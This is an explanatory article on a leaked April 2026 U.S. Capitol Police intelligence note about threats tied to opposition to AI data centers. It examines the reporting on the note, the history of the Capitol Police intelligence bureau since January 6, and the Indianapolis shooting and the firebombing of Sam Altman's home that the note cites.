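# The Capitol Police intelligence note on anger at AI data centers

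## What does the leaked note say about anger at AI data centers?

In April 2026 the Intelligence Services Bureau of the U.S. Capitol Police wrote an internal "Intelligence Note" about threats and attacks that it linked to grievances over data centers. The bureau gathers, analyzes and shares intelligence. The Capitol Police, the legislative branch's police force, protects members of Congress, their families and staff, and the Capitol grounds, and investigates threats against them, according to Newsmax's *Capitol Police* (2026).

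A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. Data centers cover a lot of land, use a lot of electricity and need water for cooling. The polling company Gallup observed in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that residents in many parts of the United States have fiercely opposed plans for new ones. The note drew attention because the bureau expected growing "concerns" for public officials even though it reported no open investigation into a threat of this kind against Congress.

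### How the note came out

Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter based in Brooklyn, obtained the note. He and Ken Klippenstein made it public in Klippenstein's newsletter, in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw and Klippenstein, 2026). In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, Hedges (2026), who interviewed Boguslaw that October, says his work has appeared in The Intercept, The Nation, Rolling Stone and several other outlets. Klippenstein previously covered national security for The Intercept and The Nation.

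The story is dated May 28, 2026, though some records give May 29. One copy from May 28 has a different headline, *New Intel Agency Eyes AI Data Center Critics*. "Bureau" is more accurate than "agency" because the office is a branch of a police force, but the body of the story still uses the phrase "newly created intelligence agency of the Congress."

"Leaked" may not be the right word either. The reporters thank Boguslaw for supplying the note but don't explain how he got it. Someone inside government may have passed it to him, or he may have gotten it through a public records request.

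The note is public, and the reporters attached it to their story as a 420-kilobyte PDF labeled "Data Center Intelligence Note." They quote only two full sentences and most of a third in the bureau's own words, a few phrases on why people oppose data centers, a passage about a man now in prison, and two social media posts the bureau had copied. The rest of their account summarizes the note and sometimes interprets it.

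### What the bureau wrote

The bureau said it had prepared the note to inform "the US Capitol Police and law enforcement personnel" about "recent threats and attacks likely linked to grievances concerning data centers." This stated purpose covers violence and threats of violence but does not include protest. By writing "likely," the bureau avoided claiming to know the attackers' motives.

Boguslaw and Klippenstein name three of the cases that the bureau described, and their wording suggests that it listed others. They infer that an attack in Indianapolis prompted the note, which they signal with the word "appears," but they quote no line in which the bureau explained why it took up the subject. Ron Gibson, a city councilman who supported a local data center project, told police that someone had fired 13 shots through his door and left a message on his porch that read "No data centers." Police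 had not arrested a suspect when the story was published.

Another case was about five years old by then, so the word "recent" doesn't fit it well. In 2021 authorities arrested Seth Pendley and charged him with attempting to blow up a data center in Northern Virginia. The bureau connected him to Congress through January 6, 2021, when a crowd stormed the Capitol. According to the bureau, Pendley claimed that he had "brought a sawed-off assault rifle into DC" that day, left it in his car and gone to the Capitol but not entered. The reporters point out that he is now in prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, 600 miles from Washington.

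The bureau also spent a full page on threats against Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Boguslaw and Klippenstein object that Altman holds no elected office and that protecting him is not the Capitol Police's job. Both points are correct, but the bureau had set out to describe attacks linked to data center grievances, whoever the target was. Whether the threats against Altman fit that purpose depends on their connection to data centers, and the reporters quote nothing from the note about that.

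None of the intended victims in these three cases was a sitting member of Congress. Gibson, a city council member, is the only elected official among them.

The reporters also quote posts by two users. One wrote that there were "thousands more rounds where this comes from" and told officials that "if you keep voting for data centers," people would start to "express ourselves via violence over words." The mention of rounds suggests that the user was commenting on a shooting, perhaps the one at Gibson's house, though the reporters do not say so. The other user called it "logical" to threaten the politicians who make the decisions, and would "rather shooters shoot up the senate than a high school." Only this second post mentions any part of Congress, and the quoted part contains nothing about data centers or AI. It may have come from a thread about a data center, but the story does not give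 the context.

According to Boguslaw and Klippenstein's paraphrase, the bureau judged that neither post was an actionable threat, which in police usage roughly means a threat serious and specific enough for officers to act on. Whether a court could treat such a post as a crime is a separate question. The bureau still copied both posts into an intelligence product. An analyst could defend this as a way to show colleagues the mood, but it is also fair to be uneasy that posts that lead to no case end up in a widely read police document.

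The reporters go further and conclude that the bureau "is monitoring social media content critical of data centers." The posts show that someone at the bureau read, or received from elsewhere, at least two angry comments, both about violence rather than ordinary criticism of a building project. The story doesn't give the platforms, the dates, the search terms or the number of posts that analysts went through to find these two. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether the bureau monitors critics continuously or made one brief search after a shooting.

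The bureau also recorded why people dislike data centers: fear that the government might use AI "to spy on Americans," harm to the environment, higher energy costs and the "loss of jobs in certain industries." These are everyday political complaints, and the quoted phrases don't describe them as extreme. The complaint about spying resembles the best-known objection to the note, which is that it shows a police intelligence office monitoring the public's opinions.

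Later coverage wrongly reported that the bureau had also cited a poll. Freiberger, in *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*, wrote for the website Gadget Review that roughly seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities "according to polling referenced in the intelligence briefings." In the original story, the reporters added the poll themselves, describing it as a Gallup poll "from this month," which means May. Gallup did the interviews between March 2 and 18 and asked a follow-up question about people's reasons in April, but Jones (2026), who wrote up the results for the company, published them on May 13. The bureau wrote its note in April, so it could not have cited them.

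The same article has a larger mistake. Freiberger wrote that worrying aloud about electricity bills "now qualifies you for federal surveillance databases," but Boguslaw and Klippenstein mention no database and do not describe anyone whose complaint about a power bill ended up in the note.

The bureau wrote that the Capitol Police was "not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress." This describes one police force in April 2026 and doesn't cover other agencies' investigations or threats against state and local officials. Boguslaw and Klippenstein restate it as an admission that "there is no evidence of any actual threat to Congress," which is a stronger claim, since a force can hold some evidence without having opened an investigation. The difference is probably small in practice, because the Capitol Police opens files on statements that fall well short of a crime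 and would presumably have opened one here if it had found anything worrying.

According to the reporters, the bureau went on to predict that AI-related policies, whether they came up in Congress or locally, would continue to meet opposition, "increasing potential concerns for public officials."

The prediction about opposition was a safe one. The part about "potential concerns" is so vague that it is hard to see what could prove it wrong. In the passages the reporters quote, the bureau did not quantify the risk, set a time frame, name a group or use the word "violence". "Public officials" covers everyone from a senator to a zoning board member.

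The sentence is contentious because it treats more opposition as a reason for more concern, while the other quoted passages are about attacks and threats. One argument for this is that if a small share of angry people turn violent, a larger angry crowd contains more of them, and the incident at Gibson's front door may already be an example. But every disputed policy produces opposition, so by the same reasoning any unpopular bill would be a security problem. The reporters complain that the bureau never explained why activism against data centers should count as anything other than free speech. That complaint is fair about the forecast, though it wouldn't be about a list of shootings and bomb plots.

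### How the reporters read it

Boguslaw and Klippenstein wrote an argument as well as a news story, and the most widely repeated phrases are theirs. They wrote that Congress "has its own CIA," that it was responding to public anger by "spying on public opposition," and that the new office was warning of legislators "in danger from an angry public." The bureau wrote none of this in the passages they quote.

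The comparison with the CIA is a figure of speech. The CIA belongs to the executive branch and mainly collects intelligence abroad, while the bureau is part of the Capitol Police, which is not one of the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community. The reporters know this, and say that the bureau grew up "in parallel to" that community. The comparison still has some basis, since Thomas Manger, then the chief of the Capitol Police, boasted in May 2025 that the force had begun to gather its own intelligence instead of only consuming other agencies'.

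"Spying" is harder to judge, because the disagreement is partly about the word. The reporters describe analysts looking at social media content. They do not report wiretaps, informants or access to private messages, so the word suggests more about the analysts' methods than the story documents. Police call this open-source intelligence, meaning information from material that anyone can see. Plenty of people would still call it spying when an officer collects their posts to assess them as a possible danger, and the posts being public does not settle whether collecting them was wise.

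The bureau described the danger to legislators as "potential concerns." The reporters make the warning sound much more urgent, then fault the bureau for lacking evidence to support that urgency. The bureau's actual wording seems less alarmist than their version, but it also makes the note seem less useful, since it isn't obvious what a police officer should do after reading that concerns may increase.

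The claim that Congress was "taking notice" is also weakly supported, because a police bureau wrote the note and the reporters name no member, committee or congressional office that asked for it.

### Who received it

The bureau addressed the note to police. Boguslaw and Klippenstein say it went to police organizations and state-level fusion centers across the country. They quote no distribution list and name no recipient, so there is only their word that this particular note was sent to those groups.

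A fusion center is a state or local office where police and federal agencies pool and share information about threats. State and local bodies own and run the centers, while federal partners contribute staff, training, security clearances, grant money and connections to federal computer systems, according to an archived Department of Homeland Security description. The centers also exchange information with private companies, the Department of Homeland Security (2022) said when it published its strategy for working with the centers. The country has 80 of them, all created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A document that enters this network can reach officers, and possibly companies, with no role in protecting Congress.

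There is independent evidence that Capitol Police intelligence is shared this way. In July 2026, the magazine Reason published the findings of another of the force's intelligence assessments, dated May 20, on security at a mixed martial arts event at the White House (*Capitol Police Anticipated Drone Plot Against UFC*, 2026). The magazine said it had obtained the assessment from a fusion center under New Mexico's public records law. This does not prove that the data center note took the same route a few weeks earlier, but it makes the reporters' claim easy to believe.

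The U.S. Capitol Police announced that it had formal agreements with more than 350 police departments, up from roughly 115 before 2025, but this is weaker evidence of how widely its intelligence notes circulate. Ravi Satkalmi, the bureau's director, described the agreements as a framework for reimbursing departments that help to protect members of Congress. Nothing in his description indicates that these departments also receive intelligence notes.

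Nothing in the story shows that lawmakers received the note. Its stated readership is "law enforcement personnel," and the recipients the reporters list are police bodies and fusion centers.

An older document hints at how the force has distributed its intelligence. U.S. Capitol Police's *Joint Session of Congress* (2020), an assessment of the coming session written two weeks before the attack on the Capitol, has a line at the top restricting its release to four sets of initials. These appear to stand for the force's Protective Services Bureau, the chief of police, the assistant chiefs and the Capitol Police Board, which oversees the force. Members of Congress at large were not on the list. A different office within the force wrote that assessment more than five years before the data center note, so it shows only that one earlier product had a restricted readership that left out most lawmakers.

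The Capitol Police had a way to reach members of Congress. In 2024 the force launched its Protective Intelligence Operations Center, which receives and sorts reports about members' safety around the clock. The U.S. Capitol Police says the center works closely with the House and Senate Sergeants at Arms, the chambers' chief security officers. Either of them could have passed a warning on to members' offices. If nobody did, legislators never saw a warning that concerned them, and the note would mostly have affected the local officers who received it. Some of those officers presumably also provide security at town hearings on data centers.

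Other police documents on the same theme surfaced within days. On May 26 (the date given in OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI*, 2026), WIRED published Boguslaw's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished material from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. In one of those documents, an assessment, New York police predicted "anti-tech violent extremist activity." On June 1, in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) reported for The Intercept on a bulletin written the previous December by a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center's analysts thought violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but acknowledged that they had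 no specific information about any plan to do so in the area.

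## What is the Intelligence Services Bureau, and how new is it?

The Capitol Police had an intelligence office for years before it had the Intelligence Services Bureau, which wrote the data center note. In December 2020 the office was called the Intelligence and Interagency Coordination Division. An archived copy of U.S. Capitol Police's *Bureaus and Offices* shows that it was part of the Protective Services Bureau, alongside the units that investigate threats and guard dignitaries. The division handled the warnings about January 6, 2021 badly, and the Intelligence Services Bureau grew out of the effort to fix it.

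### What the division knew before January 6

The division had information about possible violence before January 6. *Inside the Capitol Cops' Jan. 6 Blame Game*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), draws on internal emails and conversations with employees. It shows that the division had seen posts calling for the murder of legislators by name and for people to storm the Capitol. On December 21, 2020, the division flagged a thread on TheDonald.Win where people talked about bringing weapons and confronting lawmakers, including in the tunnels of the Capitol complex. A week later, an official at Washington's fusion center passed on a report about someone who planned to travel to the city and commit violence on January 6. That report is one of many described in *Capitol Attack* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies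 for Congress.

The division's starkest warning, "Congress itself is the target," came on January 3, on page 13 of a 15-page assessment. The summary on the first page mentioned that some protesters planned to carry weapons and that white supremacist groups might come, but it left out the point about Congress. The force's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the summary didn't match the rest of the document and that the assessment omitted the thread from December 21.

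GAO found that assessments written after January 3 no longer included the statement that protesters would target Congress rather than counterprotesters. Senate investigators concluded that none of the division's daily reports on January 4, 5 and 6 reflected the likelihood of violence described in the January 3 assessment.

GAO found that the division described possible threats on January 6 in eight documents and limited all eight to senior staff, so most officers never saw them. The division began briefing captains and higher ranks after December 30 and sent a January 3 document to sergeants and above. Ordinary officers and some of the division's own civilian staff received neither the briefings nor the document. When GAO surveyed the force, 315 of 1,782 officers answered, and 159 of them said they had received too little information and guidance before the attack, or none. Officers with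 a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so the share could be lower across the whole force.

The official reviews mostly agree. According to Roll Call's *NYPD official named Capitol Police director of intelligence*, two Senate committees concluded in a joint report that the division had "failed to fully incorporate" what it knew into all its assessments, so critical information didn't reach the force's own officers or other police. POGO (2023) recounts that the inspector general found inadequate policies and procedures for intelligence work. GAO traced the gaps to two missing rules. The force didn't require anyone to review every threat document before it went out, and it had no policy for sharing threat information internally.

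Julie Farnam, then the division's assistant director, wrote the line about Congress, according to POGO's sources. In CBS News' *Capitol Police intelligence official says she sounded alarm about potential violence*, she defended her team's work as "an excellent job" and pointed to the January 3 assessment. She has a point, because the force's leaders had a written warning. The House sergeant at arms at the time has said that he, his Senate counterpart and Steven Sund, then the police chief, agreed that the intelligence didn't justify asking for the National Guard in advance. But her team left the warning out of its own summary and its next three daily reports, which makes it hard to call the work excellent.

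### Did its leaders "dismantle" the unit that read online posts?

The harshest criticism came from the Capitol Police's own employees, whose views the force gathered in an after-action report following the attack. One section blamed intelligence leaders hired in late 2020 and included the claim that they had "essentially dismantled" a unit that analyzed online posts. Those leaders were Farnam, who came from the Department of Homeland Security, and Jack Donohue, a former New York police official who became director. The force replied that the report contained only individual opinions, not its own position.

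Farnam confirmed part of the claim. She told the House committee investigating the attack that she had "eliminated" the Open Source Section by merging it with another group, and that this made sense because the team was so small. POGO's *Insurrection's Eve* includes her testimony and the accounts of four former analysts.

The merger may have mattered less than the work Farnam and Donohue assigned afterward. They told the analysts to clear a backlog of threat cases involving individual lawmakers and to stop searching public websites on their own initiative. Two analysts from the old section told POGO that none of the cases they worked on related to January 6. In the days just before the attack, about a quarter of the division's analysts were researching the worldwide history of political assassinations and vandalism of officials' property. On the afternoon of January 5, the whole staff had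 a two-hour training session.

Analysts were reading public posts, so "dismantled" still goes too far if it suggests that nobody was. Donohue assigned two analysts to watch public sources, one by day and one by night, and in December he asked a social media monitoring company to set up an alert for the joint session of Congress. Three days after the attack, an analyst wrote to colleagues that they had been reporting for weeks on groups that intended to storm the building.

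The former analysts also had reasons to be angry. At least five said they had lost their jobs, or were about to, after speaking up, and they accused Farnam of retaliation. Her lawyer and the Capitol Police deny it. But Farnam's own account also supports the case against the reorganization. She told the committee that the division should have been looking for threats proactively and "weren't doing that," though she blamed an underperforming team that resisted necessary changes.

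As POGO concedes, nobody can say how much difference a working Open Source Section would have made. Leaders already had a document naming Congress as the target and didn't prepare for an assault on it, so they might have done no better with another hundred posts.

This history probably helps explain the data center note. An office that investigators faulted for failing to share violent posts has a strong reason to circulate the next ones it finds, even if no case follows. Scrutiny can also discourage reporting. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that they had hesitated to report on January 6 because of scrutiny of their reporting on other events in 2020. Still, the posts from December 2020 are a poor precedent for the two in the note, because analysts then had a date, a building and a crowd that was publicly organizing to go there. The posts quoted from the note include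 no date or plan.

### How the force rebuilt the office

Donohue resigned a few months after the attack, and Farnam ran the division as acting director. Thomas Manger became chief in July 2021. The following January, Manger (2022) told a House subcommittee about hundreds of improvements, listing the gathering, analysis and sharing of intelligence first.

On March 10, 2022, the U.S. Capitol Police named Ravi Satkalmi to lead the division from April (*USCP Announces New Director of Intelligence*, 2022). Farnam became assistant director again. Satkalmi had spent 11 years with the New York police, where he rose to head intelligence analysis. Before that, he was a South Asia analyst for the Defense Department and deployed twice to Afghanistan.

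Satkalmi explained his plans in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2023 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research center at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. He wanted analysts to take part in every area of the force's work, so that in two years nobody could imagine operating without them. He also wanted better technology and more partners outside Washington. No other agency has the large store of threats that members' offices pass to the Capitol Police, and he wanted to use it. One analyst had already gone through all the 2022 data by hand, and Satkalmi hoped to automate the job so that the office could see whether threats rise after political events or surges of attention on social media.

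Satkalmi said spotting trends in this material was perhaps his office's biggest responsibility, and he wanted it to become the country's leading office on anti-government violence. That helps explain the intelligence note on data centers. A detective with no case to work on would have had little reason to write it, but a shooting at a councilman's house with a note about data centers is an obvious subject for an analyst looking for the next trend.

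In March 2023 the force also updated its procedures so that officers receive intelligence that affects their operations or safety, and it now sends reports to an app on every employee's work phone. GAO considered these changes sufficient and closed its recommendation. By December 2024 the force had closed all 103 recommendations that its inspector general made after the attack. Completing those reforms doesn't necessarily mean that the force's warnings have become more accurate.

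The Intelligence Services Bureau became a separate bureau in early 2024. In *Formal Statement of J. Thomas Manger*, Manger (2024) told a Senate subcommittee on May 22 that a reorganization "earlier this year" had established it, but he gave no exact date. The reorganization moved intelligence work out of the Protective Services Bureau and into a new bureau of equal rank, with both reporting to the same assistant chief.

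How much the bureau has grown is harder to establish. Manger told senators that December that the force had increased its staff, in Manger (2024), in *Testimony of J. Thomas Manger*, but he gave no number. The chiefs' annual budget statements don't list a separate budget or headcount for the bureau either. They do show what the whole force asked for:

| Fiscal year | Capitol Police budget request |
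|---|---|
| 2025 | $906 million |
| 2026 | $967 million |
| 2027 | about $1.02 billion |

These are requests, and Congress can grant less. Most of the money is for salaries, and most of the new positions the chiefs describe are for agents who guard members or investigate threats, so a billion-dollar budget is not a measure of the bureau's size. In the latest statement, *Formal Statement of Michael G. Sullivan*, Manger's successor, Sullivan (2026), also asks for more civilian staff to support investigations and intelligence, again without giving a figure. In late 2024 Manger was still complaining that agents were doing computer research he would rather have given to civilian analysts.

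### Who does what

The bureau has two parts, the Intelligence Analysis Division and the Intelligence Operations Division. The U.S. Capitol Police's *Leadership* describes the work of the bureau as a whole, but not how the divisions share it. The bureau gathers intelligence, sends it to the force's staff and outside partners, and supports investigations by taking part in task forces with other police agencies.

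Other offices handle the threat cases. The Investigations Division, which is still in the Protective Services Bureau, looks into people who may have threatened a member. Reports first arrive at the Protective Intelligence Operations Center. Its specialists check whether the force already has a file on the matter, open one if it doesn't, and contact the office that sent the report. A supervisor then reviews the file, and the center either closes it or passes it to investigators.

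When the bureau wrote in the note that the Capitol Police was not investigating any threats to members motivated by data centers, it was describing the caseload of a different office, the Investigations Division. The bureau's analysts can read and copy angry posts for months without that division opening a case.

These responsibilities overlap somewhat. The force says its Protective Services Bureau also "collects and analyzes information," and Manger included intelligence analysis among the center's functions. He called the center the force's "fusion center," although it is an internal office and not one of the state and local centers with that name.

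Satkalmi still directs the bureau. Jessica Baboulis, the assistant chief for protective and intelligence operations, ranks above him, and Michael Sullivan, the chief, ranks above her. Sullivan became chief on June 30, 2025, and answers to the Capitol Police Board.

### Is it "newly created"?

The bureau was at least two years old when Boguslaw and Klippenstein described it as "newly created" in their story. By then, Satkalmi had been running it or its predecessor for four years.

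The older office dates back to at least February 2017, when a draft procedure cited by GAO described how the division should use open sources to track demonstrations. The title of another procedure, from February 2018, includes "Intelligence Analysis Division," which is now the name of one of the bureau's two divisions. In the summer of 2020, before the bureau existed, the Open Source Section searched social media to find out where Black Lives Matter protests would happen and what the organizers intended, according to former analyst Eric Hoar. The analysts correctly concluded that the protests posed no serious threat to the Capitol.

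The reporters were right, though, that the bureau dates from after January 6, and officials have encouraged the idea that it is new. A year before the story, Manger called it "a new, stand-alone Intelligence Services Bureau" in *Formal Statement of J. Thomas Manger* (2025). In *New US Capitol Police chief says increased law enforcement in DC* (2025), the local radio station WTOP credited him with having "built a new Intelligence Bureau." What changed in 2024 was the office's rank and independence, and it had more staff by the end of that year.

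The reorganization had nothing to do with AI, but the phrase comes right after the claim that Congress is responding to rage about AI by spying on opponents, so a reader could easily conclude that Congress set up the bureau because of that rage. Manger told senators that the reorganization followed the inspector general's recommendations and was meant to put intelligence analysis under one command and speed up the gathering and sharing of information. Boguslaw and Klippenstein, quoting someone they don't name, give another reason, which is that officials wanted to bring the force "in line" with federal intelligence agencies to get more access to them.

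### Is it Congress's own CIA?

This comparison is more accurate than the force would probably like, because the bureau collects information itself and its analysts turn it into finished reports for others to use. Manger told senators in 2025 that the bureau uses "all sources of intelligence" to identify domestic and international threats. Satkalmi has named Iran, Russia and China among his concerns, because their governments have targeted people on American soil and might try to spy on Congress.

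The bureau also works closely with intelligence agencies. By 2023 the Capitol Police had officers on FBI teams for terrorism, cyber threats and counterintelligence (work against foreign spies). It had also placed an analyst at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which, unlike the bureau, belongs to the intelligence community. She had briefed its leaders on a report the two agencies wrote together. Satkalmi was discussing plans to put analysts in fusion centers around the country. He had also talked to the agencies that protect the legislatures of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance with the United States.

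Manger boasted of a "world class intelligence bureau" at a December 2024 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Oversight of the United States Capitol Police* (2025). Boguslaw and Klippenstein quote a similar boast from an interview he gave shortly before he retired, in CBS News' *Capitol police chief Thomas Manger says Trump's pardon of Jan. 6 rioters*. Both times he was summing up his own record. He also exaggerated when he claimed that the force had previously only consumed other agencies' intelligence, because the old division collected posts and wrote its own assessments. The division's main failures were leaving information out of those assessments and sending them to too few people.

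But the force has missed information partly because it is outside the intelligence community. On January 5, 2021, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security wrote a report about a person who planned to come to Washington armed and claimed to have enough ammunition to "win a small war." They released it on January 8, two days after the attack, and never sent it to the Capitol Police. Officials told GAO that one reason was the force's position outside the intelligence community. They had also assumed the force was getting the information from someone else. The department has since rewritten its guidance on sharing, and in 2026 Sullivan described stronger partnerships with the community, but the bureau still depends on other agencies' willingness to share.

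The bureau has no foreign mission like the CIA's, and is concerned with foreign governments only when they might harm Congress. Manger, Sullivan and Satkalmi do not describe anything like covert action, in which a government tries to influence events in other countries while hiding its role.

Satkalmi had rejected the comparison in the 2023 interview, three years before the story came out. He complained that people hear "intel" and immediately think of the CIA, when he meant the discipline of intelligence. He distinguished police intelligence from the work of organizations under Title 50, the part of federal law that covers the national intelligence agencies. He said he had learned police intelligence in New York, where the goal was to produce something useful to everyone from patrol officers to the police leadership.

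The bureau is more like a large city's police intelligence unit than the CIA, but that isn't necessarily more comforting. Federal law denies the CIA police powers, while the bureau belongs to a force that can arrest people, and Satkalmi's analysts spend much of their time on what Americans post online. In 2025, Manger described the Capitol Police as "part FBI, U.S. Secret Service, and Federal Protective Services," all of which work mainly inside the United States.

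## What happened in the attacks the note cites?

Boguslaw and Klippenstein report three cases from the note. Someone shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis on April 6, 2026, and four days later someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The third case is a bomb plot that the FBI broke up five years earlier.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

The data center that Gibson supported is a $500 million project in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood. The site is a vacant lot of nearly 14 acres that was once a drive-in theater. Residents had fought the project for about six months. According to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026), lead smelting and other industry had already contaminated the soil there, and people feared that the data center would be noisy and use too much water and power. Others objected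 to tax breaks for a project with few long-term jobs. Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that some protesters carried signs on which they called data centers "the new redlining," a reference to the old practice of denying loans to Black neighborhoods.

In the local coverage, neighbors complain about pollution, utility bills and who gets the money. Almost any large industrial building could have drawn these objections, though AI is the reason developers want so many data centers.

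On April 1, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the rezoning 6 to 2. Gibson, a Democrat whose district includes the neighborhood, spoke in favor. He argued that the land had sat empty for years and that the project would bring about $22 million in investment. Some people in the audience shouted "Lies" while he spoke, Wu reported in the Washington Post article *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

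Gibson addressed the commission as the local councilor and had no vote on the project, but some national accounts reported otherwise. Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) says he "voted in favor" of it days before the shooting. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) counts him among the city leaders in the 6-2 vote. The commission is a separate body appointed by the mayor and the City-County Council, as Indiana Public Radio's *Indianapolis east side data center wins approval, despite community opposition* explains.

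He still had more influence than the other speakers. The rezoning needed the council's final approval, and the council usually passes the commission's recommendations as a group. Only the councilor for the affected district can ask for a separate vote, which would have required a public hearing, Mirror Indy reported. Gibson announced that he wouldn't ask for one, which nearly guaranteed that the project would pass, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*. So an angry opponent had a reason to single him out even though he hadn't voted. The final decision was still about a month away, and the shooter may have wanted to change Gibson's mind rather than punish him.

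The shots came shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday, April 6. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. Gibson said 13 rounds were fired in his written statement, which WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* includes in full. WIBC's local radio story, *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, gives his count as at least 15, and Indy Politics reports his estimate as between 13 and 15. The police statement mentioned only evidence of gunfire, so the usual figure of 13 is not an official count.

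Gibson's accounts also differ on what woke him. He wrote that it was gunfire, but that evening he told reporters that he had heard breaking glass and didn't realize until morning that someone had shot at the door. The second version would explain why police arrived at around 9 a.m., about eight hours after the shooting.

The evidence of motive is the three-word handwritten note on the doorstep. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but did not give a motive. The shooting came five days after a bitter public hearing, and the rezoning dispute is by far the most likely explanation. But the note does not establish whether the shooter was a neighbor, an outsider who hated AI, or someone with a private quarrel who wanted to mislead the police. Protect Martindale Brightwood, a group formed to oppose the project, condemned the violence the same day, Mirror Indy reported.

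A spokesperson said that the Indianapolis police were in charge of the investigation and the FBI was assisting (Sarnoff, 2026, *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote*). Gibson also thanked Homeland Security. Federal officers therefore knew about the case from the first day, which may be how the Capitol Police learned of it, though they could have learned of it from the national news alone.

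Police had not arrested anyone by May 4, WFYI reported, and they do not appear to have announced an arrest since.

The attack has no clear connection to Congress. Representative André Carson of Indiana condemned it on social media, but the dispute was about city zoning, and nobody has reported a threat to Carson or any other member over it.

The council approved the project on May 4 despite the shooting. In June, councilors voted to take their home addresses off public ethics forms because of the attack, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026). Opponents had more success through ordinary politics. In August, after months of protests, the council voted 23-1 for a pause on new data center approvals through 2027 and sent the proposal to the commission. The pause would not help the residents who fought the project in Martindale-Brightwood, because that project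 is exempt, WFYI reported.

### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

The bureau's page on threats against Altman presumably covers the April 10 attack, which is by far the most serious case on record and happened the same month the bureau wrote the note.

The fullest public account is FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's affidavit supporting federal charges against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Villalobos (2026) says in *Criminal Complaint* that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses at 3:37 a.m. Both houses belonged to the same victim. The affidavit identifies him only as the head of an AI company, but state prosecutors and the press have named him as Altman. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was injured. By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused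 of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and took incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document from him.

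The document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning," the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to call on others to commit such crimes. He also listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about the danger AI poses to humanity, and its title refers to "our impending extinction." The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

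If he wrote the document, as investigators believe, there is little doubt that he was angry because he feared AI would wipe out humanity and blamed the people building it. That is a very different grievance from lead in the soil or a higher electricity bill. Neither the affidavit nor the U.S. Attorney's Office's press release announcing the charges, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), mentions data centers. The full document may mention them, since Villalobos left out facts she didn't need to justify an arrest. But on the public evidence, this was an attack over AI, and the bureau had to broaden the subject of its note on data center grievances to include it.

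Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The name of the second charge is misleading, because the federal definition of a firearm includes incendiary devices and the affidavit does not mention a gun. However, state prosecutors say he brought a gun and ammunition from Texas.

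The state case has eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder. One count concerns Altman and the other a security guard, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on May 5.

His lawyers and the prosecutors disagree mainly about his state of mind. Outside his first federal hearing, his public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed an acute mental health crisis. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that he had understood what he believed to be his mission, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a later bail hearing, Ward said the defendant had sought treatment for psychosis and other problems and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said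 he had spent weeks preparing, during which he rented a car, got a gun and drove to California. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

Both sides could be right, since a person with psychosis can still plan a long trip and buy kerosene. Illness wouldn't change what the document was about, but if he acted because of a breakdown, his attack is weaker evidence that fears about AI commonly lead to violence.

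By July the court had heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of the usual prosecution. Ward said the defense was not seeking it at that time. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet ruled on whether he was guilty.

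Police also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), citing records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained, reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The records also show that he first checked in on April 6, the day of the Indianapolis shooting. If he had driven from Texas after weeks of planning, he must have set out before anyone had heard about the shooting at Gibson's front door, so it could not have prompted his trip, even though the two attacks came in the same week.

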